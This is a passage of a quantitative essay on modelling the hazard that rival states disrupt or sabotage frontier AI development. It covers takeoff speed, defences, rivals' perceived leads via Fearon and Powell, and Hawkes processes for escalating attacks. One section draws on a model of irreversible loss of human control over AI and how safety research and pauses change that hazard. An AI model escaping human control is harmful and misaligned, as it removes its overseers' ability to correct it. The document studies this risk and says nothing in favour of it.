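For disruptions by rivals, the most doubtful condition is that the hazard depends only on the leader's capability, c, because a rival's options also change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed by two countries and assumes that computing power keeps growing while capability stands still. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a follower that breaks the agreement at once needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that waits two years needs only 5.7 months. The temptation to cheat therefore grows during the pause, while a hazard written as h(c) stays constant because c has not changed.

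The effect of a faster takeoff also depends on whether the hazard stops when the takeoff ends. A faster takeoff ends the dangerous period sooner if the leader's AI makes further attacks hopeless, but it brings forward the months at the highest hazard if the rival can still attack. Suppose the state hazard in the example stays at 5% a month once c reaches 1. The chance of a disruption over 24 months is then 37% for a 24-month takeoff and 57% for a 12-month takeoff followed by 12 months at 5% a month.

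Disruptions, unlike extinction, can recur, and each one can prolong the exposure to the next. A six-month stoppage halfway through the example takeoff adds six months at a hazard of 1.6% a month, which raises H by 0.095. If an attack destroys enough to reduce capability, the takeoff has to cross part of the capability range twice.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner who bears the risk also pays to reduce it. A state facing sabotage can pay for defences, but its rival decides whether to attack. Growth in wealth and technology can also make the rival better at attacking, so we have less reason to expect the hazard to fall as the world gets richer.

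Faster progress could make a rival more or less likely to attack. Rapid gains leave less time for reassurance or negotiation, which suggests that ζ is above 1. But a takeoff that finishes before the rival can plan an attack may avoid one. The hazard could therefore rise steeply with speed up to a point and then level off or fall. In that case, a moderately fast takeoff would be more dangerous than a slow or extremely fast one.

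So the result probably holds when the rival reacts to what AI can already do, the rival's means of attack stay roughly constant, and the danger ends with the takeoff. It does not hold for disruptions by rivals in general. Splitting H into a part that depends on speed and a part that does not is still useful, because the modeller then has to state which of these conditions apply.

### Adding protection

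Protection that builds up over time can reverse the effect of speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes it in the hazard directly:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

F is a capability index like c, equal to 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering and 1 when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at a given capability and speed. The modelled event is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the paper's numbers are not estimates of disruption by rivals. They also come from a scenario fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which a month of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

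Gan proves that if research adds nothing to S, permanently cutting the share of computing power spent on capability research raises the cumulative hazard. The step hazard stays the same, but the state hazard has more months to build up. In the scenario, a rule that stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing.

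A pause can differ from a slowdown because computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster when it resumes. A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario adds 0.028 to H during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, even if nobody learns anything about safety. Starting the pause after month 12.8 adds more to H than it removes, because the AI that already exists by then poses too much hazard during the wait. The reduction also depends on the step hazard being proportional to speed. If the step hazard is convex in speed, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the reduction.

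When protection does build up, a short pause changes H at a rate that is easy to calculate. If the laboratory afterwards resumes the path it would have followed, each month of pause saves about

m · A − w,

where m is the protection added per month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard while waiting. Applied to the 24-month example with the state hazard, the formula shows how good the protective work has to be. At the start A is 0.469 and w is 0.005, so a pause pays if a month of work removes more than about 1% of the later hazard. Halfway up the index it has to remove more than about 4%, and at c = 0.9 more than about 30%. Defensive work is therefore a much better reason for an early pause than for a late one.

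For disruptions, the part of S could go to hardened data centres, better network security, spare power supplies or stockpiles of chips. None of them would protect against every kind of disruption, whereas Gan's safety knowledge reduces the whole hazard in the same proportion. A modeller could give each cause its own stock of protection, written R to avoid confusion with S:

λ = λ₁ · e^(−R₁) + λ₂ · e^(−R₂) + …

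There may be no protection against some causes. If these make up 20% of the hazard, halving the rest four times lowers the total by 75%. Using a single S for all causes would give 94%.

A stockpile mainly reduces the severity of a disruption. A laboratory with three months of spare chips can carry on as planned for the first three months of a blockade. Suppose the rate of supply cut-offs lasting at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time, and each month without chips delays progress by a month. If the study counts only delays of at least three months, a cut-off has to last six months to qualify, so the stockpile halves the rate of qualifying disruptions. That is equivalent to adding ln 2 to R. A nine-month stockpile cuts the rate to a quarter.

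Protection can also become less effective over time. In one variant of Gan's model, safety knowledge loses value as capability advances, and the laboratory loses half of its initial knowledge by the end. Defences against rivals probably age in a similar way. Software that kept out last year's AI may not keep out this year's, and stockpiled chips go out of date, though thick walls still stop small drones.

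The most serious difficulty is that defences take calendar time to build. If a site needs 18 months of work to withstand an attack, a 12-month takeoff ends before the site is protected. This is a practical case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. Building defences may also raise the hazard for a while, because a rival that sees the work has a reason to attack before it is finished. Gan's equation cannot represent that effect, since adding to S always lowers the hazard.

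### Choosing the shape of the curve

One formula for the state hazard h(c) is an exponential, which multiplies the hazard by the same factor for each equal gain in capability. Gan uses one for the hazard per unit of capability at full speed. This hazard rises ninefold over the takeoff, so three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability index. An exponential needs only a starting rate and a growth factor, but it has no upper limit, so it is risky to use beyond the range for which the modeller chose it.

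With a threshold, the hazard jumps when c passes some level. This suits modelling a rival with a clear red line, such as an AI that could disable its nuclear forces. A logistic curve smooths the jump into an S shape, which suits cases where the modeller doesn't know exactly where the line is or where several decision-makers have different lines. Both forms assume that further progress beyond the line causes little extra alarm.

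A logarithmic form grows more slowly. For example, if the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of computing power, it rises only linearly over time when computing power grows exponentially. A bounded form has a ceiling, which is plausible for disruptions because a rival has a limited number of agents, missiles and ways to cut off supplies.

The table compares five curves that each start at about 0.5% a month and reach about 5% at c = 1, with c rising linearly over 24 months. All the numbers are illustrative.

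| Form of h(c) | Monthly rate at c = 0.5 | Chance of a disruption in 24 months | Monthly rate if extended to c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6% | 37% | 15.8% |
| Threshold at c = 0.7 | 0.5% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Logistic, centred on c = 0.7 | 0.7% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Linear in c | 2.8% | 48% | 7.3% |
| Bounded, rising early | 4.3% | 60% | 5.3% |

If the modeller fixes both ends of the curve, the bounded form gives the highest total over the takeoff, so choosing a form that levels off is not necessarily cautious. The threshold and logistic forms, which grow slowest at high capability, give almost the same total as the exponential. If the modeller fixes only the start and the initial slope, the exponential gives the highest total.

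Calling a hazard linear or exponential also means little without specifying the scale of c. If 5 points on Epoch AI's index kept corresponding to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the time horizon would grow almost fiftyfold over a takeoff of 28 points. A hazard that is exponential in the index and rises tenfold over the same range would grow only as the time horizon to the power 0.6. A hazard that is logarithmic in the time horizon would be linear in the index, and so would match the linear row in the table.

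All five curves depend on capability alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, make the hazard depend on how far capability has outrun safety, in a model of whether two competing firms race or hold back. A safety threshold X rises at a fixed rate, and D is the distance of the more capable firm above it. The hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

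The hazard can jump by λ₀ when capability passes the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows, but each further unit of D adds no more than the one before. Because this is a state hazard, it continues during a pause, but it shrinks as safety catches up and reaches zero when D does. For disruptions, X could be the level of capability that existing defences and agreements can handle.

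Because X follows the calendar, this form can reverse the usual effect of speed on a state hazard. Suppose X rises from 0 to 1 over 48 months, and the monthly hazard while capability is above X is 0.5% + 4% × D. If capability stops growing at c = 1, the chance of a disruption before the takeoff ends is 30% for a 24-month takeoff and 21% for a 12-month one. But capability stays above X until month 48 in both cases, and is further above it on average with the faster takeoff. Over the full 48 months, the chance is 51% for the slower takeoff and 62% for the faster one, so a simulation that stops when the takeoff ends would wrongly make the slower one look riskier.

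## Make the hazard depend on a rival's perceived lead

A rival's motive to attack probably depends on how far behind it thinks it is. A rival that keeps pace has little reason for a desperate attack, however capable AI becomes. A hazard that depends only on the leader's capability misses this, because it is the same whether the rival is one month or two years behind.

### Why a lead can provoke an attack

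Cotton-Barratt's argument about unenforceable promises builds on a model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In the model, two states repeatedly divide something they both value, such as territory or influence, and one of them is about to become stronger. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. This can happen even if it never expects its rival to attack and the two sides agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants.

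In one of Fearon's examples, German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk one. This is a reason to model a rival's lead as raising the hazard rate rather than as an automatic trigger.

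Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for attack. Set the total value at stake to 1. Let p be the leader's chance of winning a war now, and Δ the amount by which that chance will soon rise. War destroys a share d of the value, and the winner takes the rest. A rival that attacks now can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the leader will soon be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting and won't settle for less, so the rival can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). For leaders who care almost as much about the future as the present, attacking is better when

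(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d),

which simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is the rival's expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the value saved by avoiding war. Suppose p is 0.4 and Δ is 0.3. If war destroys 10% of the value, attacking gives the rival 0.54 and waiting gives it at most 0.37. If war destroys 30%, attacking gives it 0.42 and waiting gives it up to 0.51, so the rival can do better by waiting. If war destroys half the value or more, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the condition.

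Fearon's own version treats the cost of war as a lump sum, c. The rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ in this period to p₂ in the next, and δ is the weight that leaders put on the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose each period is a year, δ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.5. If p₂ is 0.55, the declining state won't attack, however low the cost. If p₂ is 0.57, it will attack even at a cost of almost 1.3 times the value at stake each year. A small change in what leaders expect can therefore reverse their decision.

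### From a yes-or-no condition to a rate

These conditions give a yes or a no, while a hazard model needs a rate. Outsiders don't know when a rival's leaders will next consider an attack, or how costly those leaders think it would be. In an appendix, Fearon deals with the second problem by drawing a state's cost of war at random from a known distribution. The state then fights only if its cost is less than what it would lose by giving way. Adding a frequency turns this into a hazard:

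λ = ρ · P(K < L).

Here ρ is the number of times a month that the rival's leaders seriously consider attacking, K is their private cost of an attack, and L is their expected loss from waiting.

Suppose L is proportional to the perceived lead, z. Each possible cost then has a break-even lead, above which attacking is better than waiting. If most break-even leads cluster around a typical value, the hazard follows an S-shaped curve as z grows. A logistic curve is a convenient choice:

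λ(z) = 4% / (1 + e^(−(z − 6)/1.5)).

The numbers are invented. Leaders consider an attack about once every 25 months, which sets the ceiling of 4% a month. At the midpoint, a lead of 6 months, they decide to attack half the time. The scale of 1.5 months sets how steeply the rate rises around the midpoint. A steep middle section has some historical support. Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, observes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one.

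The formula assumes that leaders' costs change between reviews. Under that assumption, if the lead stays at 6 months, the chance of an attack within 24 months is 38%. If costs never change, the chance is 31%, because a rival that has already decided against attacking will probably make the same decision at the next review. With fixed costs and very frequent reviews, a rival that hasn't attacked at a given lead won't attack until the lead grows. Nearly all the risk then comes from increases in the lead, as in a step hazard, rather than from the passage of time.

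### What makes an attack likely

The fullest framework for setting these parameters comes from the research organisation RAND. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could lead to preventive war. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their key variables are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

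All four fit into a slightly longer condition for attack:

q · L > (1 − w) · K.

Here q is the chance that an attack achieves its aim, and w is the chance the rival assigns to war coming even if it doesn't attack. A high w makes attacking seem less harmful to the rival, because it expects to suffer much of the losses from war in any case. The table applies an illustrative change in each variable to the logistic curve at a perceived lead of 6 months, where the unchanged rate is 2% a month.

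| Variable | Parameter | Change | New monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Loss per month of lead | Doubles | 3.93% |
| Effectiveness of an attack | q | Halves | 0.48% |
| Cost of an attack | K | Doubles | 0.48% |
| Inevitability of conflict | w | Rises from 0 to 50% | 3.93% |

Halving q has the same effect as halving the lead, because only their product matters. The framework has no counterpart to ρ, so the modeller has to judge separately how often leaders would consider an attack.

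The expected shift in power can vary in size, speed and durability. Clark quotes the finding that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

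Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. To attack, leaders must expect a decisive and irreversible shift, think it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy bent on their destruction, and believe that force could prevent it without starting an equally dangerous general war. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The abstracts of both versions give no number, so the curve could have a low ceiling, which would keep the rate low at any lead, or a high midpoint, which would keep it low only until the lead grows.

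Fearon has since given a further reason to expect peace between nuclear powers, which is that AGI would not let one safely invade another. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To invade safely, an attacker would have to disable almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. In Powell's terms, AGI would produce a small Δ, while nuclear war would make d enormous.

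Others see more danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 article to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. The disagreement seems to depend largely on how far AI could shift power between nuclear states.

The nuclear argument is much weaker for sabotage. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists possible preventive attacks ranging from missile strikes to cyberattacks, subtle sabotage and assassination. If covert sabotage put only 2% of the value at risk, a shift in power of just over 2 percentage points would satisfy Powell's condition, although sabotage may only delay the shift. Sabotage and war should therefore have separate curves, probably with a much lower midpoint for sabotage.

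Mueller also explains why China's leaders might not want to attack. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. In either case, L would be small even if the lead were large.

### The time left to act

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A model in which the hazard only rises with the rival's lead leaves out this more likely case. A state defending a monopoly has the most reason to attack when its lead is about to disappear, so its hazard rises as its lead shrinks. The model therefore needs separate hazard terms for the leader and the state behind, and both probably depend more on the time left to act than on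 the size of the gap.

Gan's model of an agreed pause separates the lead in months, or calendar lag, from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader, which closes a share κ of the capability gap G each month. If a and κ are constant, catch-up time is

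T = (1/κ) · ln(1 + κG/a).

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the lag suggests. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. A follower with the same lag but as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion takes only 4.4 months. A hazard based only on the lag would be the same for both followers.

Gan's response window measures how long a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. It equals catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In Powell's model, war follows from an expected shift in power, but in Gan's the window shrinks during the pause while the visible gap stays the same. A year into the pause, catch-up time has fallen to 8.6 months. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret advance would have been in time at the start of the pause but would now be too late.

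Catch-up time is a natural input for the hazard of an attack by the leader. For an attack by the follower, the equivalent is the time until the leader's advantage becomes decisive, minus the time needed to prepare the attack. A follower that is six months behind and needs four months to prepare has 20 months to negotiate or learn more if the leader is 24 months from a decisive advantage, but only two if the leader is six months away. The hazard of an attack by the follower should rise as this time runs out, then fall once an attack would come too late.

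There is some evidence that officials would think in these terms. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, and those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

Time left is harder to measure than a lead, though, because it requires a forecast of the leader's progress and a judgement about what counts as decisive. Gan's figures are also only illustrative. It is sensible to run a model once with each input and see whether the results differ.

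### When the rival misjudges the lead

The hazard depends on what the rival believes, whichever input the modeller uses. On the illustrative curve, the range of 2.8 to 7.1 months for China's lag in July 2026 corresponds to monthly hazard rates from 0.42% to 2.70%.

Suppose the true lead is 3 months and the rival is equally likely to estimate it as 0 or 6 months. Its estimate is right on average, but the error more than doubles the average rate, from 0.48% to 1.04% a month, because the rate is 0.07% at a perceived lead of 0 months and 2% at 6. At a true lead of 9 months, an error of the same size lowers the average rate from 3.52% to 2.96%.

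| True lead | Lead as the rival reads it | Monthly rate if correct | Average monthly rate with the error | Chance of an attack in 24 months if correct | Same chance if one error lasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 or 6 months | 0.48% | 1.04% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| 6 months | 3 or 9 months | 2.00% | 2.00% | 38.1% | 33.9% |
| 9 months | 6 or 12 months | 3.52% | 2.96% | 57.1% | 49.6% |

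The curvature of the S explains both results. Below the midpoint the curve bends upwards, so overestimating the lead adds more to the rate than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. Above the midpoint the curve flattens towards its ceiling. Overestimates add little there, while underestimates can bring the rival back to a calmer part of the curve. For small errors, the average rate changes by about

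½ · λ″(z) · σ²,

where λ″(z) is the curve's second derivative and σ² is the variance of the error. The effect therefore grows with the square of the typical error. At a true lead of 3 months, an error of one month either way raises the rate only from 0.48% to 0.55%.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes a similar ambiguity, in which uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. In her chapter of the 2025 volume, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, in which states miscalculate, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Her argument needs qualifying, because on the illustrative curve transparency reduces the risk when the true lead is small but may confirm the rival's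 worst fears when the lead is large.

A consistent bias has a simpler effect, raising the hazard at every point on the curve if the rival overestimates the lead and lowering it if the rival underestimates the lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will track American development closely, with the help of espionage. But it also notes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persist, Chinese leaders may know the size of the lead and still not feel threatened by it.

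The leader's own mistakes also matter, but the curve leaves them out. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia was almost certain it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Russia saw no need to compromise, so Japan attacked. Fearon points out that Japan could hardly have corrected Russia's error, since Russia would not have believed claims of strength, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Similarly, an AI laboratory that revealed its methods to prove its lead might lose that lead.

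### Could promises of restraint lower the curve?

A leader could try to reduce the loss its rival expects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It could make public pledges, place assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word, or build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty.

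The main objection is the commitment problem. If AI gave the United States overwhelming power, the country might gain far more by breaking a promise than it would lose in reputation or escrow. Its leaders, or their aims, might also change. Spending heavily now to prove good intentions would not help, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack and would be willing to spend the money too. AI systems that refuse to help break the promise would be more convincing, but developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and a rival would struggle to verify that no secret system exists.

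Patell and Guest accept much of this, but think a promise need not be fully convincing. A rival may already doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States will acquire it, or that the United States would use it this way. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack.

On this curve, promises are most useful before the lead becomes large. Suppose the rival thinks a promise has a 20% chance of being kept, and would lose nothing if it were. Its expected loss falls by a fifth, which has the same effect as reducing the lead by a fifth. At a lead of 6 months, the rate falls from 2% to 1.24% a month, but at 12 months it falls only from 3.93% to 3.67%. The rival would probably also trust the promise less at the larger lead, because the leader would have more to gain by breaking it.

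Two other approaches rely less on trust. A rising state can give up some of its future strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. For AI, the leading state could share computing power or limit its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making the AI industry more resilient, for example by ensuring that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable data centres. This lowers q, the chance that an attack works, whether or not the rival believes the leader. But the rival still expects to lose just as much by waiting, so it has reason to look for an attack the defences do not cover.

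## Let one disruption raise the rate of the next: Hawkes processes

An attack that gets past the defences may lead to others. The victim may retaliate, the attacker may reuse the method, and other states may copy it. A hazard that depends only on capability or the perceived lead cannot represent these reactions. A Hawkes process can, because each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.

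### Background rate, kernel and branching ratio

The model comes from Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, which suggests epidemics, computer failures and the firing of neurons as possible uses. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ),

where the sum runs over every event before t, and tᵢ is the time of event i. The background rate μ is the part of the rate that earlier events did not cause. The kernel g gives the amount that an event adds to the rate after each length of time. The area under the kernel,

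n = ∫₀^∞ g(s) ds,

is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

The usual choice of kernel is an exponential,

g(s) = (n/τ) · e^(−s/τ),

where τ is the average delay between an event and the ones it triggers. As an illustration, let μ be 0.5% a month, n be 0.5 and τ be two months. A disruption then lifts the rate from 0.5% a month to 25.5%. Two months later the rate is down to 9.7%, and after a year it is almost back to 0.5%.

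With an exponential kernel, the added risk is greatest immediately after an event. This fits an attacker who repeats a successful method before the victim can fix the weakness. It fits retaliation less well, since a government may need months to plan a reprisal. Hawkes allows for kernels that peak some time after the event, which would represent that delay. The kernel's shape determines when further events come, and its area determines how many.

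If the process settles to a steady average rate, that rate must equal the background rate μ plus n times itself, because each event triggers n more. The long-run average is therefore μ/(1 − n), or 1% a month in the example. The formula holds only if n is below 1.

### One event and its descendants

The multiplier 1/(1 − n) is easier to understand from a family tree, a picture that *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (Cui, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) credits to Hawkes and Oakes. Some events, called immigrants, arrive independently at the background rate. The number of children each immigrant has follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, and each child has children of its own in the same way.

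An immigrant has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. Counting the immigrant itself, the average size of the family is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

The expected number of events is 2 when the branching ratio n is 0.5, 5 when n is 0.8 and 10 when n is 0.9, so a small error in a high branching ratio changes the expected number a lot.

Most families are smaller than the average. With n at 0.5, 61% of immigrants have no children, while 8% start a family of five or more events. With n at 0.8, the figures are 45% and 25%. A planner who prepares for the average number of attacks in a sequence will usually see fewer than that, but will occasionally see far more.

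### Why the chance of a first disruption stays the same

If no past event is still affecting the rate when the takeoff begins, the rate stays at its background level, μ, until the first disruption. The chance of at least one disruption is then 1 − e^(−H), where H is μ added up over the period. Cui and colleagues give the same formula for the wait until the first immigrant, an event not triggered by an earlier one.

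At 0.5% a month for 24 months, H is 0.12 and the chance of at least one disruption is 11.3%, whatever the branching ratio. A branching ratio of 0.5 doubles the expected number of disruptions from 0.12 to 0.24, counting descendants that arrive after month 24. If τ is two months, about 0.22 of that 0.24 falls within the 24 months. The 11.3% of takeoffs that have any disruption therefore have about two on average.

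The formula requires a hazard whose path is fixed in advance, but here the events themselves change the path, so putting 0.24 into the formula gives the wrong chance of at least one disruption, 21.3%. An analyst working with real data could easily make this mistake by counting every event in a long record, finding an average rate of 1% a month, and treating the events as independent.

A recent disruption raises the chance of another. If one happens just before the 24 months begin, it adds 0.5 to the hazard, which raises H to 0.62 and the chance of at least one further disruption to 46%. A model therefore needs a list of recent disruptions as well as a starting level of capability.

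A terminal event ends the run, so self-excitation can affect its probability only through the smaller events that come before it. Suppose acts of sabotage have a background rate of 5% a month for 24 months, and each act has a 5% chance of starting a war. If the acts don't trigger each other, the chance of war is 5.8%. If their branching ratio is 0.5, the expected number of acts doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 and the chance of war rises to 10.6%. These higher figures include acts triggered after month 24.

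The example gives every act the same chance of starting a war, but later acts in an exchange may be more severe. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that the loss from each cyberattack does not depend on how many came before it, but they acknowledge that losses may grow during a burst. If acts of sabotage escalate in the same way, the example's figure of 10.6% is too low.

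### Two rivals who provoke each other

Hawkes also defined a version with several types of event, each of which can raise the rate of the others. For two rivals, A and B, the rates are

λ_A(t) = μ_A + Σ g_AA(t − tᵢ) + Σ g_AB(t − tⱼ)

λ_B(t) = μ_B + Σ g_BA(t − tᵢ) + Σ g_BB(t − tⱼ),

where tᵢ are the times of A's attacks and tⱼ those of B's. The area under g_AB is the average number of attacks by A that one attack by B directly triggers. The four areas form a matrix, Γ, with each side's effect on itself on the diagonal and the cross effects off it. The long-run average rates are (I − Γ)⁻¹μ, which is the matrix form of μ/(1 − n). I is the identity matrix and μ is now the list of both background rates.

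The matrix's largest eigenvalue takes over the role of n. It is the factor by which the number of attacks grows or shrinks from one generation of the family tree to the next, once the mix of attackers has settled down. If it is below 1, exchanges die out. If both sides have an own effect of s, and the cross effects are a and b, it equals

s + √(ab).

Suppose each attack directly triggers an average of 0.2 more attacks by the same side and 0.6 by the other. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8 and the multiplier is 5, so an attack by A leads on average to 2.9 attacks by A, including the original, and 2.1 by B. A model of A alone would have a branching ratio of 0.2 and therefore a multiplier of only 1.25.

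The table keeps each side's own effect at 0.2 and varies how strongly it responds to the other. All the values are illustrative.

| Attacks by A that one attack by B triggers | Attacks by B that one attack by A triggers | Largest eigenvalue | Average total if A attacks first | Average total if B attacks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
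| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | No limit | No limit |

The eigenvalue depends on the product of the two cross effects, so either side can break the loop by not retaliating. If A never retaliates, the eigenvalue falls to 0.2 however strongly B reacts to A. But this supports restraint only if the other parameters stay the same. If B no longer fears retaliation, it may launch more unprovoked attacks, which would raise μ_B.

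With cross effects of 0.9, the eigenvalue is 1.1, so each generation of attacks is on average larger than the one before, and the expected total is infinite. Even so, 82% of the exchanges that start with a single attack die out by chance, usually after a few rounds.

In the remaining exchanges, attacks escalate faster when the delay between them is shorter. With an exponential kernel and an average delay of two months, the expected rate of attacks doubles about every 14 months, so a short takeoff might end before the escalation gets far. With an average delay of one week, the rate doubles about every seven weeks.

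### Let capability change both parts of the rate

The background rate and the branching ratio can both depend on the capability index, c:

λ(t) = μ(c(t)) + Σ n(c(tᵢ)) · k(t − tᵢ).

Here k is the kernel rescaled to have an area of 1, so it describes only the timing of follow-up events. The background rate depends on current capability, while the number of follow-up events depends on capability when the triggering event happened.

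If more capable AI gives a rival a new motive for an unprovoked attack, μ should rise with c. If it makes an existing exchange of attacks harder to stop, for example because automated systems can retaliate within hours, n should rise with c. Only a rise in μ changes the chance of a first disruption. Replacing the constant background rate with the state-dependent hazard used earlier, which rises tenfold over the takeoff, raises that chance from 11.3% to 37%.

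A branching ratio above 1 doesn't cause an immediate explosion. The table compares two constant branching ratios with one that rises steadily from 0.2 to 1.2 over 24 months, passing 1 just after month 19. The background rate is 0.5% a month throughout, and the numbers are again illustrative.

| Branching ratio | Chance of at least one disruption | Expected disruptions, average delay of two months | Expected disruptions, average delay of one week |
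|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 11.3% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 throughout | 11.3% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rises from 0.2 to 1.2 | 11.3% | 0.35 | 1.7 |

Fewer than five months remain after the branching ratio passes 1, which is time for only two or three generations of attacks with a two-month delay, but about twenty with a one-week delay. The shorter delay raises the expected number of disruptions to 1.7, although almost nine takeoffs in ten still have none. That is an almost fivefold increase when n rises to 1.2, whereas shortening the delay makes no difference here when n stays at 0.2. A modeller who lets n grow with capability therefore also needs to decide whether AI shortens the delay.

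### What financial markets show about passing 1

In *State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling*, Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen (2018) give a real example of a system that repeatedly passes 1 and recovers. In their model, the kernel depends on the state of the system at the triggering event, as in the equation above, and each event can move the system to a new state. The background rate is constant, but they note that it could also depend on the state.

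They fitted the model to a year of orders for Intel shares on Nasdaq, using two and a half hours from each of 250 trading days. In one version, the state was the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which was usually one cent, the smallest possible. When the gap widened, orders triggered about twice as many further orders of the same kind, and the largest eigenvalue was consistently above 1. Activity would have kept growing if the wider gap had lasted, but the gap tended to close, which brought the eigenvalue back down.

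AI capability has no similar tendency to return to a safer level. It rises between events, whereas the state in Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen's model changes only when an event happens. A takeoff model should therefore let c grow between disruptions and let each disruption slow or reverse that growth. If disruptions do little damage, capability stays in the range where n exceeds 1, and disruptions keep escalating until something outside the model stops them.

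They show that if the kernel has a maximum height, as the exponential kernel does, the number of events in any fixed period is finite, even in states where the eigenvalue exceeds 1. A simulated 24-month takeoff will therefore always finish, though a few extreme runs may account for most of the average number of disruptions.

### Disruptions that make the next one less likely

An attack can also use up the means for another. A saboteur who exploits a secret software flaw usually reveals it, and a spy who damages equipment may have to flee. A negative kernel can represent this effect, called inhibition, but several events close together could then push the rate below zero, which is meaningless.

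One solution is to add the background term and the effects of past events, then pass the total, x, through a function that is never negative. *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (Boyd, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) uses log(1 + e^x). The drawback is that the effects no longer add up directly, so the area under the kernel is no longer the average number of further events.

Another solution is to add the excitation as before and then multiply the result by a factor between 0 and 1 for the inhibition. *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) takes this approach. For sabotage, the rate could be

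λ(t) = [μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)] · e^(−Σ r(t − tᵢ)),

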